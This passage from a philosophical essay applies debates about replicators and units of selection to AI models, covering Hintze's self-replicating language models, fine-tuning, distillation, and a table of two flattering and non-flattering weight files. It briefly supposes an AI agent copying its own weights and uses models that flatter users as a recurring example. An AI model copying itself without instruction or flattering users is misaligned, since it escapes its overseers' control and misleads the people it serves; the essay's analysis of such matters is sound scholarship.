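A more recent defense of material overlap distinguishes *reproducees*, which are objects that something reproduces, from reproducers, which have some autonomy in the process. On this account, Darwinian individuals are reproducers with a high degree of control over their own reproduction. The distinction would explain why genes, viruses and cells differ in status even though they all multiply.

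A weight file fits the description of a reproducee. A person or a program reads the file and writes the copy, and the file contributes only the pattern. An AI agent that can operate a computer might copy its own weights and start the copy running, but even then the deployment does the copying, using its software, hardware and permissions. If only one of two deployments of the same checkpoint could write files, only that one could copy the weights. The deployment might have enough autonomy to count as a reproducer, but the file would still be a reproducee.

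If weights are reproducees, it is misleading to say that they get themselves copied. The weight-centered view can survive this, since genes are about as dependent and geneticists still learn a great deal by counting them. Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to reproduce them, can also include things as dependent as weights. The more serious difficulty is that if developers do the copying, their reasons help explain why weights are copied, and those reasons include price and licensing terms, which do not depend on the weights alone.

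### A language model that reproduces through text

In the main experiments of Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models*, each offspring must develop before it can reproduce. A parent passes on only its genome, a short program. The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and contained instructions for building and training a small language model.

Reproduction takes two steps, both carried out by a fixed software environment called "the box". First, the box runs the genome as a program, which builds a new network and trains it on a single text, the phrase "Let there be life!" followed by the genome itself. Training stops when the network has learned the text well enough, or after 5,000 steps. Second, the box gives the trained network the opening phrase and records its output one byte at a time. If the training has worked, the output is the genome, which the box can run to make the next generation.

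The genome is both a program to run and a text to learn. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed the same arrangement for self-reproducing machines, which would use a description of themselves both to build their offspring and to give the offspring a copy. Mutations arise because a language model picks each byte at random according to its probabilities, so even a well-trained model sometimes writes a wrong byte.

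Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes from each model. Of these, 14 were exact copies in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third, which implies roughly one wrong byte in 5,000. None of the 17 inexact copies could reproduce. In one case the errors changed the name the program gave the trained network when saving it, so the box could not find it.

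Every mutation in this lineage was fatal, so Hintze could not use it to test whether mutations are heritable. To do that, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program but which the network still has to learn. One offspring wrote "evs." where its parent had "ever", and it could still reproduce. All 20 of its children had the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

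For the selection experiment, Hintze used an ancestor that copied itself badly, with only about 5.5 percent of its offspring being exact copies. The ancestor's genome had 48 extra lines that together determined settings such as the network's width and its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Damage to one line would shift a setting slightly without breaking the program.

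A population of 100 descendants then competed under a fixed computing budget. Each used part of its budget for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. The box drew the next 100 at random from all the offspring, with no separate reward for accuracy. In the early generations only about a tenth of the population could reproduce, but by the sixteenth an average of 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that made the network wider and one that raised its learning rate. All 88 members that could still reproduce at the end had inherited both.

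An earlier run ended in extinction because the box chose parents by how little compute they used in training, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. The population died out in generation 18 because the mutant's offspring never acquired the capacity to reproduce, which is a failure of development in Griesemer's sense.

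No child in these experiments received any of its parent's weights. The genome contains a procedure for learning weights, but not the weights themselves. The box also stops each program from reading the others' directories, so a child cannot take its parent's model file. The first of the two winning mutations widened the network from 8 to 9, which gave the child more weights than its parent, so the child's weights could not have been a copy of the parent's.

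Language models can therefore evolve without weights as their replicators, which contradicts the necessity claim. The experiments do not contradict Dawkins's general view, because the genome text is a good replicator by his standards: it lasts, multiplies and usually survives intact. The weights play the role he gave to bodies. They last for one generation, and how well they work determines how many good copies of the genome they produce.

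In Hintze's experiments with mutated copies of weights, average scores on a block-catching task rose from 50 percent to at most 60 percent in up to 5,000 generations. A lineage with a text genome reached a perfect score on the same task in 107 steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the text lineage had a mechanism that concentrated mutations in the part of the genome that controlled the task, while the weight lineages mutated everything together. Even so, adaptation in these experiments did not depend on copying weights, and the lineages that copied them improved only modestly.

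Griesemer's view that evolution can improve inheritance, and does not have to begin with accurate copying, fits the selection experiment well. But the text lineages have no material overlap. He could consistently classify their evolution as non-biological, but that would not help explain why the two mutations spread. Variation, heredity and differences in success are enough to explain their spread.

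Turtel could reply that a pattern in the weights did persist, because every successful network contained whatever made it write out the genome. That is true in a sense, but the pattern reached each child only as text, and each network had to learn its own way of storing it, sometimes with a different number of weights. Once a parent had written the genome for its child, the parent's weights no longer affected what the child became.

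## Godfrey-Smith's argument that selection does not need replicators

Hintze's language models evolved without copying their weights, but each generation still received a text genome that usually survived intact. Evolution might therefore still need something that passes on its structure faithfully, even if that isn't the weights. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith argued that it does not. He wanted to keep the concept of a replicator but have biologists use it to explain less, and to do this he first had to define replication.

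### What counts as a replicate

A definition of replication can easily be too loose. If a replicator is anything that reappears because earlier generations helped produce later ones, human thumbs are replicators. A definition can also be too strict. The philosopher Kim Sterelny and two colleagues had proposed that replicators come from mechanisms whose biological function is to make copies. Godfrey-Smith objected that evolutionary theory has to explain how such mechanisms evolved from more haphazard replication, so the definition of replication cannot require them.

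By his own definition, Y is a replicate of X if Y resembles X in some relevant respect, and if X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the resemblance. Thumbs don't meet the second condition. A man who loses a thumb still has children with ordinary thumbs, because his thumb didn't produce theirs. A photocopied page meets both conditions. The page can't be copied without a machine, but the marks on the original explain the marks on the copy. If somebody had added a word to the original, the copy would have it too.

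A copied weight file meets the definition for the same reason. If a technician changes one number in the file before copying it, the copy will contain the changed number. The definition does not require material overlap, so retroviruses pose no problem for it, and it doesn't matter that people and computers do all the copying. Godfrey-Smith's argument therefore gives no reason to deny that weights are replicators. It challenges the claims that selection needs them to be replicators and that being replicators puts them in control.

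Fine-tuning is a less clear case, because whether the new model is a replicate of its parent depends on which feature is being compared. Godfrey-Smith held that something can be a replicator with respect to some changes and not others. Suppose a model flatters users and is bad at arithmetic, and a developer fine-tunes a copy of it on arithmetic problems. The new model still flatters users, but it can now add. The parent's weights have replicated with respect to flattery but not arithmetic, and different training text could have reversed that.

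A merged model is not a replicate of either parent. On Godfrey-Smith's account, a child produced by sex is never a replicate of its mother or its father, however genetically similar they are, because neither parent alone is responsible for the overall resemblance. Parts of the child can still be replicates. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, usually come from the mother alone. Similarly, if a developer takes one block of a network unchanged from a single parent, that block is a replicate even though the whole model isn't. In distillation, the old model may cause the new one to behave like it even though their weights have nothing in common, so if anything is replicated, it is the behavior.

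### Three changes to the replicator's role

Godfrey-Smith first dropped the idea that replicators copy themselves. Biologists often wrote that genes replicate themselves or program the organism, but he thought "replicatee" would often be a better word. Bacteria can more or less copy themselves and individual genes cannot, but both are replicators. If an AI agent copied its own weight file without instructions, that would be important, but the weights would be no more of a replicator than when a technician copied them.

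The second change separates two things that people use replicators to explain: how complex structure reappears in every generation, and how differences pass from parents to offspring. Godfrey-Smith agreed with the advocates of developmental systems theory that the first takes the whole life cycle. Replicators are useful for explaining the second. To explain why a company's next model will write grammatical English, we need its training text, network design, chips and engineers. To explain why one family of fine-tuned models flatters more than another, it may be enough to point to a difference in the weights they started from, even if those weights are a poor explanation of why the models can write grammatical English.

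Only the third change, that replicators are not essential to evolution, contradicts the necessity claim. Faithful copying is an absolute standard, although a vague one, whereas selection needs offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. In his 2007 paper, Godfrey-Smith pointed out that any degree of resemblance short of 100 percent will be enough for selection in some populations and too little in others. Suppose that raters score models for flattery from 0 to 10, and that a fine-tuned model usually scores within a point of its parent. If the population's scores run from 1 to 9, children are much more like their parents than like other models, and selection can move the average. If all the scores lie between 5 and 6, the same fine-tuning could leave children no more like their parents than like other models. Fine-tuning is equally accurate in both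 populations, so selection cannot require a fixed level of accuracy.

A defender of replicators can reply that in living things this looser heredity depends on genes, which are copied faithfully. Godfrey-Smith agreed that it generally does, but he considered this a fact about life on Earth, not a requirement for evolution. He used a thought experiment to show how heredity could work without faithful copying.

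### Reverse translation

Cells use DNA to make proteins, but they cannot read a protein back into DNA. Godfrey-Smith imagined an organism that could do both. Its life cycle has four stages:

1. Its parents supply DNA, which starts the new organism off.
2. The organism uses the DNA to make proteins.
3. The DNA breaks down, and the proteins regulate themselves without it.
4. At the end of the cycle, the organism reads its proteins back into DNA for the next generation.

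A mutation in the DNA at the first stage changes the proteins, which in turn change the next generation's DNA. A change to a protein at the third stage is also inherited. Selection could act on such organisms even though no gene lasts through the life cycle.

The replicator here is hard to identify. The new DNA resembles the old DNA, which helped to produce it, so it is a replicate if the causal route can be indirect. The proteins are not replicates of the DNA, because a chain of amino acids doesn't resemble a sequence of DNA bases, but each generation's proteins do resemble the last generation's and descend from them. That gives two replicators for a single inherited difference. Godfrey-Smith suggested treating the whole series of DNA and proteins as one replicator that takes different physical forms. He thought this stretched the concept, though perhaps not too far.

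He then imagined making the cycle more complicated, with more physical forms and more outside influences on each conversion. The resemblance could be lost at any added step, and it becomes less true that one earlier thing is responsible for a later thing being like it. In the extreme case, all we can say is that the whole network of causes somehow passes on differences from parents to offspring. Selection can still occur, because variation, heredity and differences in success can all be present, even though there is no replicator.

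One could reply that the DNA and the proteins contain the same information, and that this information is the replicator. Godfrey-Smith thought this only restated the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several competing analyses of information and little agreement on which suits which subject. The same difficulty affects Hendrycks's argument that selection favors whatever spreads an agent's information, if "information" is supposed to be one thing that persists through weights, datasets and designs.

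Something like reverse translation happens when a young bird learns a song from an adult. The song exists as sound, then as a structure in the young bird's brain, then as sound again, and a change in either form can be passed on. Godfrey-Smith considered these songs good candidates for replicators, though less straightforward than genes. Human culture is usually messier, and he expected true cultural replicators to be rare, or confined to photocopier cases that matter little for theory.

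Distillation is similar in that the old model's weights produce text, which then shapes the new model's weights. With one teacher, one student and no editing of the text, it is much like birdsong. Commercial training can be more like the complicated version of the thought experiment. Suppose a company has model A write a million answers, pays raters to discard those they dislike, mixes the rest with answers from model B and with human writing, and trains model C on the mixture. C may flatter users more than other new models because A flattered its users. But the raters' tastes, B's answers and the proportions of the mixture could each have changed how much C flatters. With a population-level account, we can say that the successors of flattering models tend to flatter without deciding whether any one thing in this chain is a replicator.

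The thought experiment shows that selection can occur without replicators, but not how much such selection could achieve. Godfrey-Smith was cautious about this. He discussed the view of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that evolution keeps producing new things only if what parents pass on can take indefinitely many forms. They gave reasons to think that, in chemistry, only nucleic acids such as DNA can reliably transmit so many forms.

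Weights can also take an enormous number of forms, and computers copy them reliably. This is probably the best reason in the 2000 paper for thinking that replicators matter to the evolution of AI. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry recognized human language as the one other system of transmission as powerful as nucleic acids. Distillation uses language, so even if open-ended evolution requires such a system, AI developers have an alternative to copying weights.

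### Darwinian populations in degrees

*The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* treats the approach of Lewontin and Godfrey-Smith as a research program of its own, less demanding than that of Dawkins and Hull and more generally useful. It reached its fullest form in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which starts from populations. A Darwinian population is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. To qualify at all, it must meet roughly Lewontin's three conditions. Beyond that minimum, populations are Darwinian to different degrees, and Godfrey-Smith rated them on several scales. Five of these are the most useful for AI:

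- *heritability*, or how reliably offspring resemble their parents;
- *variation*, or how much the members differ;
- *competition*, or how far one member's reproductive success comes at the expense of another's;
- *continuity*, or whether small changes in a member make only small changes to its success;
- *dependence on intrinsic character*, or how far differences in success come from what the members are like in themselves, as opposed to where they happen to be.

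If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can reproduce, the twins differ in success but not in intrinsic character, and biologists attribute the result to chance. Continuity matters because selection builds complex features from many small improvements, which is difficult if any small change can be disastrous. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core feature of the clearest cases, but adds that competition isn't enough by itself. Replicators would put a population near the top of the scale for heritability, but a population can have a useful degree of heritability without them.

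Godfrey-Smith also distinguished three kinds of reproducer. A *simple* reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing. A *collective* reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* gives the human body as an example, because muscle cells make more muscle cells and people have children. It contrasts the body with a city, whose inhabitants reproduce individually but not as a community. A *scaffolded* reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, depends on machinery outside itself.

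Weight files are scaffolded reproducers. Like viruses, they can still form a Darwinian population, but the scaffold can affect which of them reproduce. If a repository changes the order of its search results, some models may have more descendants and others fewer, even though no weights have changed.

### What to count

Before rating a population of AI models, we have to decide what its members are. Botanists face the same problem with strawberries, whose runners grow into new plants that could be counted as offspring or as more of the same plant. The biologist Daniel Janzen took the second view of dandelions grown from asexually produced seeds. Godfrey-Smith quotes his description of all the plants descended from one such seed as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". By that reasoning, ten thousand identical weight files are one scattered individual.

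Godfrey-Smith disagreed, because the same rule would mean that bacteria dividing without mutation were only growing, when in fact they reproduce and evolve. He thought that reproduction makes new particular things, whether or not they are duplicates. Each copied file can therefore count as a member of one population, and each distinct checkpoint as a member of another. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, suggests that the way we count may depend on our purpose, since identical twins deserve two votes but may form a single unit in some other sense. We should count files to find out how many machines a flaw could affect, but counting checkpoints is usually better for finding out which traits future models will have.

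Some cases may not involve a new individual. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins of the same type to misfold. Godfrey-Smith doubted that this was reproduction, because the prion passes on only its shape, to a protein that already existed. If a developer fine-tunes a model on another model's text and it picks up the other model's preference for owls, the fine-tuning likewise changes a model that already existed. If the fine-tuned model counts as the other's offspring, it does so only with respect to that preference.

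### Two populations of models

Godfrey-Smith didn't apply his scales to AI, so the ratings that follow are a rough extension of his method. The first population is the fine-tuned models on an open repository such as Hugging Face. It is large and has abundant variation, and its heritability is fairly high because each model begins as an exact copy of its parent. Models compete for developers' time and attention, but this competition is weaker than among animals that need the same food, because downloading a model leaves it available to everyone else.

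Continuity is mixed because light fine-tuning usually changes a model's behavior only slightly, but a slight improvement can move a model to the top of a ranking and give it many more descendants. Dependence on intrinsic character is also mixed. A model's success comes partly from its weights and partly from its license or the fame of whoever released it, so two identical files posted by different people could have very different numbers of descendants. These models form a Darwinian population, but not one of the clearest cases.

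The second population consists of one company's successive releases, and it barely qualifies. If each version replaces the last, every version has exactly one successor. The versions differ from one another, but they all leave the same number of offspring, so there is no selection among them, however quickly they improve. Version 5 does displace version 4, but it is version 4's only offspring, not a rival that outcompeted it. Heritability may also be low, because the company can train a new version from scratch with a different design.

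There may be more selection inside the company before each release. If developers train twenty candidate checkpoints, test them and build on the best two, the candidates vary and only two of them have descendants. A rise in flattery between version 4 and version 6 could come from selection among candidates that the public never saw. It could equally come from a change in the training text that affected all twenty, and we can't tell which from the sequence of releases alone.

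Rainey (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Rainey asks how humans and AI might form a new kind of evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they gave rise to complex cells, and describes several routes. In one, powerful AI systems show "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce. Rainey compares this to the inheritance of acquired traits and calls it non-Darwinian. In another, AI systems have their own cycles of descent with modification, so selection can act on them directly, and they might form partnerships with people as symbiotic species do.

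Rainey places today's large language models broadly in the first group, because they do not reproduce independently. This fits a company that keeps updating one product, but it fits an open repository less well, because one base model there can have hundreds of fine-tuned descendants while another has none. These lineages still depend on developers, but scaffolded reproducers always depend on something external. A scale with intermediate positions therefore describes these models better than a choice between persistence and independent reproduction. Rainey acknowledges that replicating AI lineages would blur the boundary between evolution and design, which would make it hard to say what counts as reproduction. Although Rainey uses the word "replicating", the second route requires only heritable variation and reproduction, which a lineage could have without copying any part faithfully.

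Rainey also describes how companies could become better at reproducing. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring. If a business stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit people and form a new business that resembled the old one. Market competition could then favor the combinations of business and AI that produced descendants most reliably. The population to study would then consist of whole organizations, and the AI's weights would be only one part of what they inherited.

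### Perfect inheritance at a finer grain

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat agrees with Godfrey-Smith that inheritance can be imperfect, but only when selection is considered alongside other processes, such as mutation and chance. *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?* (Bourrat, 2019) calls this the *contextual* perspective and contrasts it with the *pure* perspective, which considers a population in which selection is the only process at work. Bourrat argues that inheritance in such a population must be perfect, because any difference between offspring and their parents in an inherited characteristic comes from mutation, not selection.

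Godfrey-Smith's example has two parents that reproduce asexually. One is 2 units tall and has two offspring, and the other is 4 units tall and has four. The offspring resemble their parents imperfectly, and the average height rises from 3 units to 3.38. If all the offspring had been exactly as tall as their parents, the average would have risen to 3.33. So if height is inherited and affects reproduction, selection accounts for most of the rise and imperfect inheritance for the rest.

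The same heights could also arise if the two parents had the same inherited makeup and one was taller only because it lived where there was more food. If its offspring stayed nearby, they would be tall too. Parents and offspring would resemble each other, and tall individuals would have more offspring, but Bourrat does not count this as natural selection because the differences come from location. An AI lineage could show the same pattern if its models kept flattering users only because one company trained each of them on the same customers' ratings.

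Bourrat also warns that a trait that varies smoothly can depend on something that offspring inherit exactly. Height, for example, may vary by tiny amounts while offspring inherit the factors behind it unchanged. So even though models inherit flattery imperfectly, that doesn't prove that there is no replicator underneath. Turtel's patterns of weights could be such a replicator, if somebody could find them. Whether inheritance is perfect also depends on how finely we describe it. A flattering model and its flattering offspring are exactly alike if we record only whether each one flatters, but they differ in many places if we compare their individual weights.

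This supports the weight-centered view less than it may seem to. Bourrat uses "perfect" to mean exact copying most of the time, and he compares the pure case to a body under a single force without friction, an idealization that may not exist in nature. He grants that we do not need replication to explain what selection does in populations where other processes also operate. Distillation can also provide perfect inheritance if we can choose how coarsely to describe a trait. A flattering model can train another model that is exactly like it under the coarse description, without passing on any weights.

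The pure perspective is useful for separating the effects of selection from those of training. When people copy some unmodified files more than others, neither copying errors nor training contributes to the change in the files' proportions. Fine-tuning adds a second influence, which can even cancel the first. Godfrey-Smith describes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals vary in a heritable trait, such as wealth. Those with the most of it have the most offspring, but offspring tend to have a little less of it than their parents. The two effects balance exactly, so the next generation has the same make-up as the last. Similarly, developers might prefer to build on flattering models because users like them, while each round of fine-tuning removes some of the flattery. If the two effects balanced, the average level of flattery would stay the same even though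 selection favored it.

### Replicators as a product of selection

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, went further than Godfrey-Smith and argued that natural selection requires neither replicators nor reproduction, and that selection can produce both. He started with an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains survive and collect on beaches. The remaining grains are on average more resistant than the original mixture, although none of them reproduced. Bourrat called this weak selection. He agreed that it would almost never build anything complex, and used six computer simulations to show how it could lead to a kind of selection that does.

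The first simulation began with 5,000 individuals, each with a fixed chance of surviving each time step, chosen at random between 0 and 99 percent. None could reproduce, and the population soon died out. In the second, one mutant could have up to ten offspring per step, but none of them inherited this ability, and the population died out after about 700 steps. In the third, reproducing individuals passed the ability on to at most a fifth of their offspring, which was enough for the population to recover its full size and persist. But offspring did not inherit their parents' chances of survival, and the best survivors never made up much more than 5 percent of the population. In the fourth, offspring did inherit those chances, and the best survivors took over.

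The last two simulations let inheritance itself evolve. Mutations were equally likely to make an individual pass on its traits more accurately or less accurately. In the fifth simulation, after about 104,000 steps, more than 99.5 percent of individuals could reproduce, and they passed the ability on almost perfectly. In the sixth, all individuals initially passed on the ability to reproduce but not their chances of survival. The average chance of survival rose slowly from 50 percent to 57.5 percent over about 130,000 steps, then quickly reached the maximum once inheritance had become accurate. Accurate inheritance spread because it preserved traits that helped the descendants of individuals that had it, while mutations that made inheritance worse tended to cause their own loss.

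These results depend on a supply of suitable mutations, including ones that improve the accuracy of inheritance in small steps, so they show that replicators could have arisen this way but not whether they did. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life*, propose a compatible history for real cells, in which early protocells contained networks of chemical reactions and could divide and undergo selection before they had genomes. Genetic elements later joined them as partners. Selection also made copying more accurate in Hintze's experiment, on a much smaller scale.

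Computers could copy files exactly long before anyone trained a language model, so selection among models did not produce the accuracy with which computers copy model weights. Selection could still improve the less reliable routes of inheritance. If developers want each new model to keep a certain manner, they will keep the training methods that preserve it and drop the others, and inheritance through text will become more accurate over time. Bourrat's simulations suggest that selection, once under way, tends to favor accurate inheritance. The exact copying of weights is therefore no evidence that selection among AI systems depends on it.

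## The objection that gene-level accounts are only bookkeeping

Selection may not need replicators, but computers copy weights exactly, so we could record every change among AI models as a change in the number of copies of each weight file. Biologists can keep the same kind of record for genes. The *bookkeeping objection* is that such a record lists the results of selection but not their causes, much as a shop's accounts can show a loss in March without showing that roadworks kept customers away.

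A critic can make this objection and still accept that genes, or weights, are replicators. The objection concerns the interactor, the entity whose interactions with its environment cause some replicators to leave more copies than others. A count of copies is an outcome of selection, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes questions about interactors as questions about the process, not the outcome.

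### From Gould to Sober and Lewontin

The objection is older than *The Selfish Gene*. In 1931 the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote that selection relates to "the organism as a whole and its environment" and not to genes as such (quoted in Ågren 2023, *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis*). The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument against Dawkins in a 1977 essay, "Caring Groups and Selfish Genes". Gould argued that because a gene is a stretch of DNA inside a cell, selection can favor it only by favoring the body around it, which succeeds because it is stronger, say, or better insulated. He called genes "the unit of variation" and individual organisms "the units of selection" (quoted in Idiomdrottning, *Unit of Selection*). He also denied that each part of the body comes from a single gene, so selection for longer legs is not selection for one particular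 stretch of DNA.

Dawkins agreed that bodies, which he called "vehicles", usually interact directly with the environment, but he thought an explanation of evolution could concentrate on the genes inside them. To answer him, critics had to show that a gene-level explanation leaves out something important.

In 1980, the philosopher William Wimsatt argued that biologists can track evolution by gene frequencies, but need the fitness of whole combinations of genes to calculate how those frequencies will change. He also listed habits of thought that lead researchers to overlook such things. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, an online summary of his list, includes "descriptive localization", which means describing a relation as if it were a property of one thing. Fitness is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, but saying that a gene has a fitness of 0.84 makes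 fitness sound like a property of the gene alone, such as its length.

Two years later, in "Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection", the philosopher Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin gave the objection its best-known form. They granted that we can always calculate an average fitness for a gene, but argued that the average can be an artifact of the arithmetic that corresponds to no cause in nature. Their main example was a gene that is most useful when a person has only one copy.

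### When both alleles do equally well

Many genes come in different versions, called alleles, and a person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The gene involved in sickle-cell anemia has a normal allele, A, and a sickle allele, a. Where malaria is common, people with one of each (Aa) survive best. People with two normal alleles (AA) have less protection against malaria, and people with two sickle alleles (aa) have severe anemia. In an invented example, 80 percent of AA children reach adulthood, along with all Aa children and 20 percent of aa children.

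Suppose also that 80 percent of the alleles in the population are A, and that people choose partners without regard to this gene. Out of 10,000 newborns, 6,400 will be AA, 3,200 Aa and 400 aa. The survivors will be 5,120 AA, 3,200 Aa and 80 aa.

If we count alleles instead of people, the newborns had 16,000 copies of A and 4,000 copies of a. The survivors have 13,440 and 3,360, which is 84 percent of each. Both alleles therefore have an average fitness of 0.84, and A still makes up 80 percent of the total. These averages show no selection between the two alleles, yet 1,600 children have died, none of them Aa, and the death rate among aa children was four times the rate among AA children. When the survivors have children of their own, random mating restores the original proportions of the three types, and the same pattern of deaths follows.

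The averages match only at this frequency. If half the alleles are A, its average fitness is 0.9, against 0.6 for a, so A becomes more common. If 95 percent are A, the figures are 0.81 and 0.96, so A becomes less common. Selection therefore brings A back to 80 percent from either side. The survival rates of the three types of people never change, but each allele's average fitness depends on how common the other is. Sober and Lewontin hold that the survival rates for pairs of alleles describe the causes, and that the averages for single alleles merely follow from them.

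They supported this with the requirement that a cause of survival should not raise the chance of survival in some circumstances and lower it in others. The sickle allele fails this test because it helps a person whose other allele is normal and harms one whose other allele is also sickle.

### Genes as one another's surroundings

Kim Sterelny and the philosopher Philip Kitcher replied in "The Return of the Gene" (1988) that the mistake was to average over different environments. An allele's environment includes the allele it is paired with, just as a moth's includes the color of the trees. Sterelny and Kitcher therefore divided the alleles into two groups according to their partners.

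Among alleles paired with an A, copies of A survive at a rate of 0.8 and copies of a at a rate of 1, so a does better. Among alleles paired with an a, copies of A survive at a rate of 1 and copies of a at a rate of 0.2, so A does better. A biologist who keeps the two groups apart can see strong selection in opposite directions and explain why the totals don't change. This account includes the deaths that the totals leave out, and it still describes only alleles.

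Ågren traces this wide notion of environment to a 1918 paper by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. Fisher's method implies that the rest of the genome is part of an allele's environment, just as rainfall and temperature are.

According to *Why the Gene Will Not Return* (Lloyd, 2005), Sterelny and Kitcher concluded from their reply that every selection process has at least one fully adequate description in which genes are the causes. They also held that there are no "targets of selection", meaning things that selection must act on. In 1990 they and the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters dismissed the search for the real unit of selection as "muddled metaphysics".

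Waters himself defends a more even-handed pluralism. In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, Waters (1991) denies that each selection process has a single correct level. We can treat either a pair of alleles or a single allele as the thing under selection, with the rest as its environment, and both descriptions can be true. He also rejects the requirement that a cause must never have opposite effects in different environments. We have good reason to doubt this requirement, since dark wings hide a moth in sooty woods and expose it in clean ones. If the requirement prevents alleles from being causes, it should prevent dark wings from being causes too, and Sober and Lewontin would then lose the clearest cases of selection on organisms.

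### Lloyd's answer

The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd asked where the gene-level theorists got their numbers. In the sickle-cell example, "the fitness of A when its partner is a" is 1, which is the survival rate of Aa people. The other fitness values are also survival rates of people with particular pairs of alleles. Lloyd concluded that Sterelny and Kitcher had renamed the parts of a model of selection on pairs of alleles, so that an interactor became part of an allele's environment, without finding a new cause.

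A more complicated case makes her point clearer. In the 1960s Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn studied the t-allele in house mice. A male with one copy passes it to well over 80 percent of his sperm instead of the usual half, but a male with two copies is sterile. Even after allowing for both facts, they found fewer t-alleles in wild populations than they expected. House mice breed in small groups, and in some groups every male had two copies, so the females had no fertile mates and the group died out. Lewontin and Dunn needed selection at three levels, on sperm, mice and groups, to explain what they found.

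Waters showed how to rewrite this story for a single allele. The allele's environment includes its partner allele, the sex of the mouse carrying it and the make-up of that mouse's group. We work out the allele's fitness in each combination of these and average the results, weighted by how common each combination is. Lloyd did not object to the arithmetic, but she asked how anyone would have known to include the group, since Lewontin and Dunn had found its effect by investigating whether whole groups were dying out. Sterelny and Kitcher proposed to divide up the environments with a statistical test that the philosopher Robert Brandon had developed for finding interactors, and Waters suggested adapting a test of Lloyd's. In her view, all three were thereby taking a side in the debate they had called pointless.

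She added an argument from Lewontin about prediction. To calculate an allele's average fitness in the next generation, we need to know how often it will have each partner. We can work this out from its frequency alone only if the alleles combine at random. Suppose that 80 percent of alleles are still A, but that after heavy inbreeding 80 percent of people are AA, 20 percent are aa and nobody is Aa. Every copy of A now has the survival rate of an AA person, 0.8, and every copy of a has that of an aa person, 0.2. A therefore has four times the fitness of the other allele, although the allele frequencies haven't changed. We can't distinguish the two cases without looking at pairs. A biologist could instead measure each allele's fitness in every generation, but couldn't use those measurements to predict its fitness in the next.

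Waters answered that facts about pairs and groups belong to neither side, so a gene-level model can use them as facts about the environment. Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues (2005) replied in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* that it matters who can find such facts. The researchers who worked out sickle-cell inheritance used a model of pairs. George Williams, by contrast, had advised biologists not to look for higher-level selection unless a gene-level account failed. Lloyd and her co-authors wrote that most biologists had treated this advice as law. They knew of no case where gene-level theorists had discovered a higher-level cause that the other side had missed.

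Waters also appealed to the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causes, which says, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. By that standard alleles are causes. Replacing one sickle allele in an aa child with a normal one would raise the child's chance of survival from 20 percent to 100 percent. Lloyd and colleagues called Woodward's theory valuable and sensible, but replied that Waters had not answered Lloyd's earlier arguments about what the causal agents are and whether a purely gene-level theory can make predictions. The replacement also turns an aa child into an Aa child, so the result fits a model of allele pairs just as well.

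Lloyd's points about discovery and prediction are harder to answer than her other arguments. A researcher who knows only how many copies of each allele exist cannot tell which environments to separate, or what the next generation will look like. Mathematical derivation cannot settle the matter, since her co-authors describe the two kinds of model as derivable from each other. Lewontin's argument applies in both directions, as Lloyd recognized, because a model of pairs must specify how alleles separate when parents make eggs and sperm.

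By 2005 the two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Waters accepted that the rival models represent the same underlying interactions, and that practical considerations often favor models with several levels. Lloyd and her co-authors accepted that gene-level models are useful for calculation and for guiding research. They still disagreed about whether treating a single allele as the unit of selection gives a different causal account or only redescribes the old one. Even if the choice of unit is a matter of convention, some groups of mice did die out because their males were sterile.

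Critics can make this objection without claiming, as Gould did in 1977, that selection acts only on organisms. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, treat interactors as the causal unit of selection and find them at several levels, including genes. Biologists still use gene-level thinking despite the objection. Ågren describes this thinking as influential and still contentious, and notes that it usually agrees with inclusive fitness theory, which keeps the organism at the center but counts its effects on its relatives' reproduction. Biologists can use whichever approach suits the problem, provided they don't treat an average over very different circumstances as an explanation.

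### Two files in two markets

None of these writers discussed AI, but their argument extends to it easily. Suppose that companies use two weight files, A and B, in two markets, coding and chat. Only B flatters its users. Chat customers enjoy the flattery, but programmers are annoyed when B praises broken code. In coding, the number of deployments using A grows by a factor of 1.5 each quarter, while the number using B halves. In chat, the factors are reversed. Each file starts with 100 deployments in each market.

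| Deployments | Start | After one quarter | After two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in coding | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| A in chat | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| **A in total** | **200** | **200** | **250** |
| B in coding | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| B in chat | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| **B in total** | **200** | **200** | **250** |

In the first quarter, flattery tripled a file's growth in chat and cut it by two thirds in coding, and each market went from an even split to three to one. But the average growth factor was 1 for both files, so an analyst with only the totals would conclude that flattery has no effect on which models spread.

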